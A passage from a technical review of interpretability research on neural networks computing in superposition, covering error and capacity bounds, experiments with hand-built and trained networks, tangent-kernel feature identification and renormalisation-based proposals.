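2. Write each feature into a new random code, which uses values of 1 and −1 on about √(m/k) neurons.
3. Round each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from ReLUs.

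Without noise, every neuron would hold a whole number. If the noise is below 1/3, the rounding restores that number exactly and so removes all of the old error. The new codes overlap, which adds an error of about √(k/m) that does not depend on the old one. With twice as many layers as the original circuit, the network can therefore handle up to about m^(3/2) features per layer, for fixed k and ignoring logarithms. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

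The benefit appears only in very wide layers. With four active features, the variance of the noise at each neuron is about 2F/m^(3/2), where F is the number of features and m is the number of neurons. At a width of 10,000, all the neurons are likely to round correctly only if F is below about 2,800. Features can outnumber neurons only at widths of about 200,000 or more. The proof's requirement that every neuron round correctly is stricter than a real network would need, since a few errors would do little harm.

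### Counting parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, limit how many ANDs a network can compute but do not estimate the error. They ask how large a network must be for its parameters to be able to encode any list of T ANDs, in any order. Each list requires different parameters, and there are at least T! orderings, so the parameters must hold about T log T bits. A network with a few m × m weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of m² bits, so it can compute at most about m²/log m ANDs. For example, one matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and eight bits per weight could encode at most about 460,000 ANDs. The bound still holds, with a smaller constant, if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction, below one half, of the relevant inputs.

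They also give a construction that almost reaches the limit, with a width of order √T log T. Their simplest example, which rearranges F features, shows how the construction controls noise. Each feature has a code of about log F of the m neurons. Each neuron reads about F log F/m features, and each of these contributes an average error of about log F/m for every active feature. The errors are all positive, so they add up to a constant times F log²F/m². At a width of about √F log F, the noise is small enough for a threshold to remove it completely.

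These codes use far fewer neurons per feature than those of Hänni and colleagues, so fewer features disturb each neuron. But one shared neuron changes a feature's readout by more, about 1/log F instead of √(k/m). The basic construction also allows only two active features, and allowing k multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2^k·log F.

| Task | Width, ignoring constants | Inputs covered | Source |
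|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of F features, each with its own input | log⁸F/ε² suffices | All with at most k active | Hänni and colleagues |
| Boolean circuit with F features per layer and many layers | F^(2/3)k² suffices, ignoring logarithms | All but a negligible fraction | Hänni and colleagues |
| Any ordered list of T ANDs | √T log T suffices | All with at most two active | Adler and Shavit |
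| The same task | √(T log T) is necessary | More than half of the relevant inputs | Adler and Shavit |

The first width can be much smaller than the last, even though all pairs of F features give about F²/2 outputs, because there is only one all-pairs function. The network therefore needs no parameters to specify which ANDs to compute. The readout selects the ANDs, and its weights do not count toward the width. Adler and Shavit instead require the network to deliver its chosen outputs in compressed form, ready for the next layer. Shi and colleagues add that requiring exact answers does not explain the gap, since a threshold turns any readout with an error below 1/2 into an exact answer.

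### Many small networks inside a large one

In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel proposed a more general framework, in which the circuits are small networks that can compute almost anything. There are T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, and the large network has m neurons per layer. Together the circuits need more neurons than the large network has, so Td exceeds m, but only k circuits are active on any input.

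Their error calculation for several layers was wrong, and Bushnaq and a co-author later corrected it. The corrected version divides each layer into d blocks and copies each circuit neuron onto S neurons in one block. The readout averages the S copies. Any two circuits share at most one neuron per block, and the chance that they share one is about S²d/m. A shared neuron contributes 1/S to the readout, so the mean squared overlap is

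(S²d/m) × (1/S²) = d/m

The number of copies cancels out, so an inactive circuit picks up an error of about √(kd/m). This is the bottleneck formula √(k/m) with m/d in place of m.

A larger error appears in the second layer. An inactive circuit has no signal, but its weights remain in the network and pass on the noise it has picked up. Some of that noise reaches neurons that active circuits are using. Adding the contributions of T circuits gives an error variance of

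T × (d/m) × (kd/m) = kTd²/m²

If every circuit passed on its noise in every layer, the error would grow by a factor of √(Td/m) per layer, which is above 1 whenever Td exceeds m. The original embedding allowed errors to grow too fast in this way. The correction assumes that small disturbances leave an inactive circuit's ReLUs off, so noise can travel only through neurons that an active circuit is using. The error variance in active circuits then grows linearly, to about (ℓ−1)kTd²/m² at layer ℓ, and the error in inactive circuits does not build up.

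The typical error is small only if T is well below m²/(kd²). Keeping every circuit accurate on every input requires T to be below about m²/(k²d²), ignoring logarithms. The extra factor of k comes from treating the errors as Gaussian and estimating the largest one over all possible inputs. Only the direct overlap has a strict bound, of about k/S, because circuits share at most one neuron per block. The capacity formula therefore extends a central-limit estimate to rare events. It agrees with the parameter count, because T circuits contain Td² weights per layer and the large network has m².

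A first-order expansion in 1/m would fail here because it would drop the larger of the two error terms. With T fixed, the first-layer variance kd/m is first order in 1/m, while the second-layer variance kTd²/m² is second order. But the second-layer variance is Td/m times the first-layer variance, and superposition means that Td/m is above 1.

### A test with rotations

In a later experiment, Bushnaq and co-workers set the weights of such a network by hand. Each circuit had four neurons per layer and rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle in each of five layers. An on-off signal indicated whether the circuit was active. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits, which would have needed 2,228 neurons per layer without sharing. Each circuit neuron had six copies.

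The rotation circuits had similar weights, which violated one of the framework's assumptions. The researchers therefore embedded the average weights separately and added terms to the error formula. They guessed one of these terms and then checked it by simulation.

With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for the first four rotations. With two or three active, it did so for only the first three. All 557 circuits beat the guess for the first two rotations when one was active, but for only the first rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit did not beat the guess even at the first rotation.

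The predictions were good while errors were small but became far too low in later layers. For one active circuit, the formula predicts a mean squared error of about 0.03 after the fifth rotation. The measured error was by then at least 1, which is more than 30 times the prediction and no better than guessing the mean.

The researchers attribute the failure to inactive circuits switching on. Each circuit's on-off signal passes through a step function that removes errors below 0.25. Larger errors get through and activate more neurons, which let through more noise. Each neuron that an inactive circuit shares with an active one adds 1/6 to the inactive circuit's on-off signal. The step function removes the error from one shared neuron, but two add 1/3, which is above the limit. When two circuits are active, about ten inactive circuits share a neuron with each and so exceed the limit. A Gaussian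 with the same mean and variance would predict about three, because the central-limit estimate fails when the error comes from a few large contributions.

One of the researchers later said that the framework works when T(d/m)² is below 0.004. The network with 557 circuits exceeded this limit, at 0.0089. With four-neuron circuits and 1,000 neurons, the limit allows 250 circuits, as many as would fit without sharing neurons. The test therefore confirmed the error formula only where superposition was unnecessary. If the same limit holds at larger widths, a layer of 10,000 neurons could hold 25,000 such circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing.

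### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A fixed random embedding placed the inputs in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, which also carried them past the neurons to the output. The network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, since its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the ReLU functions perfectly and ignores the rest. They called this compressed computation. They suspected it might differ from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparse inputs than they expected.

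Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the embedding. Its 100 directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the residual stream mixes the inputs. This makes the task equivalent to fitting ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the overlaps between the directions. When they removed M, the advantage disappeared. Shi and colleagues report that the advantage was greatest when the mixing had a scale of about 0.03. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by the same amount, so the original network happened to have nearly the most favourable amount of mixing. Its apparent success at computing in superposition came largely from interference between the stored inputs.

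Bhagat and colleagues built a solution from M alone that reproduced the general pattern of the losses but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single training runs.

In a third study, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained 50 neurons to compute ReLU for 100 inputs, without the mixing or a residual connection. With squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, all the functions had nearly equal errors. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs.

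A rough comparison shows why the exponent matters. Suppose ignoring a function causes an error of e, while sharing neurons gives all 100 functions a smaller error. With squared error, sharing is better only if this smaller error is below 0.71e. With fourth powers, the threshold rises to 0.84e because large errors count for more.

According to Shi and colleagues, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether the network used the shared code by moving one input's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the largest output moved to the second input. Approximating the weights with only three numbers gave a loss within 13 per cent of the trained network's. These results are good evidence that a small network can learn to compute in superposition, although its outputs were on average only about 0.81 times as large as they should have been. Separately,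 in two-layer networks trained on pairwise ANDs, Micah Adler and colleagues found signs of the neuron sharing that Adler and Shavit had proposed.

The networks in the compressed-computation dispute have only one layer of neurons, so they receive no noise from earlier layers. That noise was the largest error in the framework for many small circuits. One of that framework's developers imitated it by adding random errors to the inputs of a one-layer network. In these preliminary experiments, each circuit connected to only a few neurons when the noise was added, but not otherwise.

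## Can the tangent kernel of a trained network separate features in superposition?

The calculations so far take the features as given. In a real network someone has to find them first, and the neural tangent kernel might help, because it records which outputs change together when the weights change. An expansion around random weights cannot supply this kernel once training has arranged the feature directions, but anyone who has the trained weights can compute it directly. (Uncited calculations below are again short and unpublished.)

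Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tried this on the toy autoencoder. The idea comes from the formula for a lazy network's predictions after training on inputs X with targets y:

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

In the lazy limit, Θ is the kernel at initialisation. The empirical NTK hypothesis is that the same formula, with the kernel computed after training, also describes some networks that are not lazy. If this is true, and a few eigenvalues of the kernel are much larger than the rest, the leading eigenvectors should hold most of the information about how the network computes its outputs. Lin's networks are not lazy, so the theory motivates the experiment but does not guarantee it will work.

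### Building and reading the kernel matrix

Lin trained autoencoders to convergence on 500 inputs with 50 features. The importance of feature i was 0.8^i, so the first feature was about 56,000 times as important as the last.

| Dimensions, m | Probability a feature is active, p | Mean number active, k | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 35 | Low |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | High |
| 40 | 0.1 | 5 | Low |

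Each of the 50 outputs has a gradient at each of the 500 inputs, which makes 25,000 gradients. Their inner products form a 25,000 × 25,000 matrix, and each of its eigenvectors has one entry for each input-output pair. To compare an eigenvector with feature i, Lin built a vector of the same length that contains the values of x_i in the entries for output i and zeros elsewhere. A large inner product between the two means the eigenvector follows the strength of feature i.

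In every setting Lin tested, the ordered eigenvalues fell sharply in two places. One drop came after the 50th eigenvalue, which matches the number of features. The other separated the features the network could reconstruct from those it could not. As a check, Lin counted the features with |W_i|² above 0.75, and the count equalled the size of one of the two eigenvalue groups.

The alignment depended on how Lin weighted the gradients by importance. The regression formula assumes that all errors count equally, so Lin multiplied the gradients of output i by its importance raised to the power β/2. In theory β should be 1, and with this value the leading eigenvectors aligned with the most important features. With β = 0.3, which reduces the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest from 56,000 to about 27, the leading eigenvectors matched all 50 features almost one to one, with both high and low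 superposition. But Lin chose this value by trying several and comparing the results with the known features, which would be impossible in a network whose features are unknown. Lin also shows the alignment as heatmaps, without a numerical score.

This experiment appears in the original October 2025 paper and a February 2026 revision, but not in the May 2026 revision. The abstract of the version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also titled *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, lists modular addition and a language model but no superposition toy model.

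### Features or outputs?

The autoencoder has 50 features and 50 outputs, so the drop after the 50th eigenvalue could reflect the number of either. The comparison vectors add to this ambiguity because each is non-zero on only one output.

When the network has dropped a feature, the feature's direction W_i is close to zero and output i is nearly constant. The gradient of output i with respect to its own bias is then the same at every input, which adds a constant vector on output i to the kernel. This vector contains no information about x_i, but because feature values are never negative, its cosine similarity with the comparison vector for feature i is 0.87√p, or 0.72 at p = 0.7 and 0.27 at p = 0.1. In dense data, the kernel can therefore appear to contain features that the network has dropped. A network with fewer outputs than features would be a better test.

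### The kernel of the triangle

The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows that the kernel can nevertheless separate overlapping features. Lin gives a closed form for the autoencoder's kernel, which we can also obtain by differentiating the output. Let h and h′ be the activation vectors for inputs x and x′. If output i is on at x and output j is on at x′, then

Θ_ij(x, x′) = δ_ij(1 + h·h′) + (W_j·h)x′_i + (W_i·h′)x_j + (W_i·W_j)(x·x′)

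where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. If either output is off, the entry is zero. The last term contains the overlap W_i·W_j, so the kernel does depend on interference.

If every training input has exactly one active feature and the biases are zero, the ReLU in the triangle sets the other two outputs and their gradients to zero. For two inputs with different active features, every term in the formula is zero. For two inputs with the same active feature, at strengths t and t′, the only non-zero entry is 1 + 4tt′. The kernel therefore splits into three blocks, one for each feature, even though the feature directions overlap. With strengths uniform between 0 and 1, the leading eigenvector of each block has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its feature.

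If two blocks have the same leading eigenvalue, any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so the analysis finds the space the features span but not the individual features. Lin's unequal importances help avoid this problem.

Each block also has a second eigenvector, with an eigenvalue about 14 times smaller. This may explain a pattern that Lin left for future work, though nobody has checked. In the network with high superposition, the heatmap of eigenvectors against features split into two lines, each sorted by importance. If each feature has a strong and a weak eigenvector, the weak ones for important features would appear among the strong ones for less important features.

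### What the kernel says about the size of the error

Now let features 1 and 2 of the triangle both be active with strength t. Interference halves both outputs, from t to t/2. The kernel entry that couples them is

Θ₁₂(x, x) = t²/2 + t²/2 − t² = 0

A small training step that corrected output 1 at this input would leave output 2 unchanged, although both outputs have an error of half the signal. The size of a kernel entry therefore does not indicate the size of the cross-talk. Neither does the alignment between eigenvectors and features, since it does not use the network's errors. Lin's experiment measures which features the kernel contains, and a network could score well on it whether its cross-talk is small or large.

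If training has converged without weight decay, the full regression formula does reproduce the trained outputs on the training inputs exactly, including the cross-talk error, at any width. Before the ReLU, each output is quadratic in W and linear in the biases, so the network's outputs are an exact linear combination of their own gradients, with W/2 and b as the coefficients. At convergence, the errors y − f are also perpendicular to the gradient with respect to every parameter. Therefore f is the perpendicular projection of y onto the space that the gradients span. The formula computes the same projection, provided that a pseudo-inverse, which ignores zero eigenvalues, replaces the inverse. For the importance-weighted loss, the result requires β = 1.

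At m = 10, the autoencoder has 550 parameters. Rotating the bottleneck does not change the output, which removes 45 directions, so the gradients span at most 505 of the 25,000 dimensions. The training error is the part of y that lies outside this space. It depends on the targets and on which eigenvalues are zero, and it cannot be determined from the 50 leading eigenvectors alone.

Computing the kernel requires the trained weights, and anyone who has those can run the network and measure the error, so this exact agreement is not a prediction. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, estimate the loss from F, k and m before training. The trained kernel could still help explain an error if we keep only the kernel's leading eigenvectors and measure how much of the error remains, but nobody appears to have published this test for superposition.

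### Features that are not outputs

Lin's other experiments avoid the confusion between features and outputs. In the first, a network with 512 hidden neurons learned to add two numbers modulo 29. Networks of this kind solve the task with sines and cosines of the inputs, called Fourier features. The kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. After a rotation within each group, the eigenvectors in the first group matched the Fourier features of each input, and those in the second matched the Fourier features of the inputs' sum and difference.

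The second group appeared around the 90th pass through the training data, when the network suddenly began to answer unseen pairs correctly. But the first group was present before training, because the kernel contains the factor x·x′, which depends only on the data and has the symmetry that produces Fourier features. A feature in the kernel is therefore not always one the network has learned.

The May 2026 revision adds an experiment with a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. In the main run, the network used four Fourier features of the sum, and the leading eigenvectors of the final layer's kernel captured them almost completely, with an overlap of 3.97 out of 4. In a run where the network reached only 67 per cent accuracy, the overlap was 4.36 out of 8.

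Lin also analysed Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, using 1,024 passages from a collection of simple stories. Lin tested whether any of the kernel's 25 leading eigenvectors at each of the model's 18 layers identified grammatical properties of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or a past-tense verb. The score was the probability that a random example with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 14 properties, the best eigenvectors averaged 0.89. The best directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in the activations, averaged 0.85. The eigenvectors scored higher on 13 of the 14 properties, and on 36 of 41 comparisons in three further samples of text.

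These results are evidence that the kernel finds meaningful directions in networks that are not lazy. As Lin acknowledges, they are correlations, and nobody has shown that changing the network along one of these directions changes its behaviour in the expected way. The results also don't measure cross-talk.

### Averaging out the interference

A more ambitious proposal would remove interference from an explanation of a network using renormalisation, which physicists use to describe a system at a chosen level of detail. They average over the finer details, then adjust the remaining parameters so that the simpler description still predicts the quantities they can measure.

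The Gaussian theory of cross-talk is a simple case of such averaging. It keeps one feature and replaces all the others with random noise of the same variance. We no longer know which features caused the error on a given input, but we can still estimate the average loss.

Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob argued for a much broader use of these methods in *Renormalization Redux* (2025). They start from the infinitely wide network, in which neurons do not interact, and treat corrections in 1/width as weak interactions. They hope that renormalisation could subtract the noise from destructive interference and leave only the meaningful features. They list this among research questions they call "wildly speculative", and the post reports no experiment on superposition. It cites experiments by David Berman and colleagues on handwritten digits, in which renormalised models predicted better than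 the plain infinite-width kernel. Greenspan and Vaintrob warn that this result is unlikely to extend to tasks that need more feature learning.

When researchers explain a network in terms of features, they usually measure how much of its behaviour the explanation fails to reproduce. Vaintrob made the most concrete suggestion in reply to a comment, proposing that they should at least model this remainder as near-Gaussian noise, which assumes that it has no regularities beyond correlations.

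Earlier sections suggest when this would work. In the autoencoders of Guo and colleagues, with 50 active features, Gaussian noise predicted the loss fairly well, and the remaining discrepancy came from lopsided noise, which a near-Gaussian model could include. In the hand-built network of rotation circuits, the approximation failed because a few shared neurons caused most of the error. It would also fail if the explanation had missed a whole circuit, such as one that multiplies two features, because correlations alone can miss the circuit's effect. Vaintrob expects the remainder to be near-Gaussian only once the explanation captures everything that generalises, so a remainder far from Gaussian could be a sign that something is missing.

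### Tigers, cutoffs and noise

One commenter on *Renormalization Redux* asked whether the approach assumes that trained networks stay fairly uniform, as they are at initialisation. The commenter imagined trying to understand a tiger from chemical measurements at scrambled locations in its body, and asked whether the method could discover that the tiger has different tissues or could only describe its overall thermodynamics.

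Vaintrob replied that the authors do not want to assume uniformity and do not believe that real AI systems are in the Gaussian regime. Vaintrob compared networks to semiconductors, in which impurities interrupt a regular crystal. Physicists can treat the nearest impurities individually and average over the distant ones. Similarly, one might describe a particular behaviour with a few specific circuits and treat all the others as background noise.

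This is a reasonable answer for the rotation circuits, where counting shared neurons individually gives a better estimate than a Gaussian. But it requires some interfering circuits or features to be much stronger than the rest. In an equiangular frame, every pair of features overlaps by the same amount, so no feature has near neighbours to treat separately. Unequal frequencies could still make some features contribute much more interference than others. If 10,000 features have equally large overlaps and the i-th most frequent has frequency proportional to 1/i, the top 100 cause 53 per cent of the cross-talk variance, compared with 1 per cent when all are equally frequent.

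A physicist objected that the post never names its regulator, a cutoff that removes unwanted detail, such as a maximum energy. In this view, renormalisation requires a cutoff because it means adjusting a theory's parameters so that its predictions do not depend on that cutoff. The post's ratios, 1/width and depth/width, might be cutoffs, or they might only be used to count terms in a series.

They answered that in discrete systems a rule for grouping variables can take the place of a regulator. In Roberts and Yaida's theory, for example, the rule is to pass a distribution of activations through one layer. They regard depth/width as one cutoff and expect the data to supply another, but say they do not yet know how the two fit together.

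Another commenter doubted that anyone can tell noise from signal by looking only inside the network. Even the predicted probabilities of the next word contain unimportant details, because a language model's text may drift off topic and return without any consequence. Someone therefore has to decide which of the model's errors matter before averaging over the rest. This problem does not arise for a toy autoencoder, because the experimenter chooses the features and the loss.

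### An agenda for guarantees

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal into a research agenda in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They address the question of noise by having the user specify a set of features, a scale and cutoff, the behaviour to preserve, and an acceptable error. The method should then return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on how much the discarded features can affect that behaviour. They call this property separation of scales.

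The agenda departs from the earlier post in how it treats scale. It treats width as a control parameter that helps determine how a network learns, not as a direction along which to average. Candidate scales include the level of detail in a text and the eigenvalues of a kernel. Greenspan and colleagues do not choose between them, and expect to identify suitable scales largely by experiment. They cite Lin's paper as early progress, though Lin also co-wrote the agenda.

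They propose a toy model of renormalisation and a general tool for extracting features at several scales, but neither exists yet. The toy model is meant to show how features combine and change with scale rather than how they interfere, so it would not directly provide a theory of cross-talk.

Kernel eigenvalues can understate the relevance of rare features. In the triangle example, the leading eigenvalue for a feature is proportional to the number of training inputs on which the feature is active. A feature that is active a hundred times less often has an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller, even if the network represents it equally well, and a cutoff would discard it first. Greenspan and colleagues note that their programme could fail in a related way, because a component may shrink as one averages over detail and still have a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

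A worst-case guarantee also needs more than an accurate average. In the bottleneck with random directions, the most harmful choice of active features produced about 20 times the typical cross-talk, and any bound that covers every input must allow for that much. Greenspan and colleagues say that a probabilistic bound is a more realistic goal than a strict one. Vompa has already derived such bounds for random cross-talk in a bottleneck, using the geometry of random directions without renormalisation.
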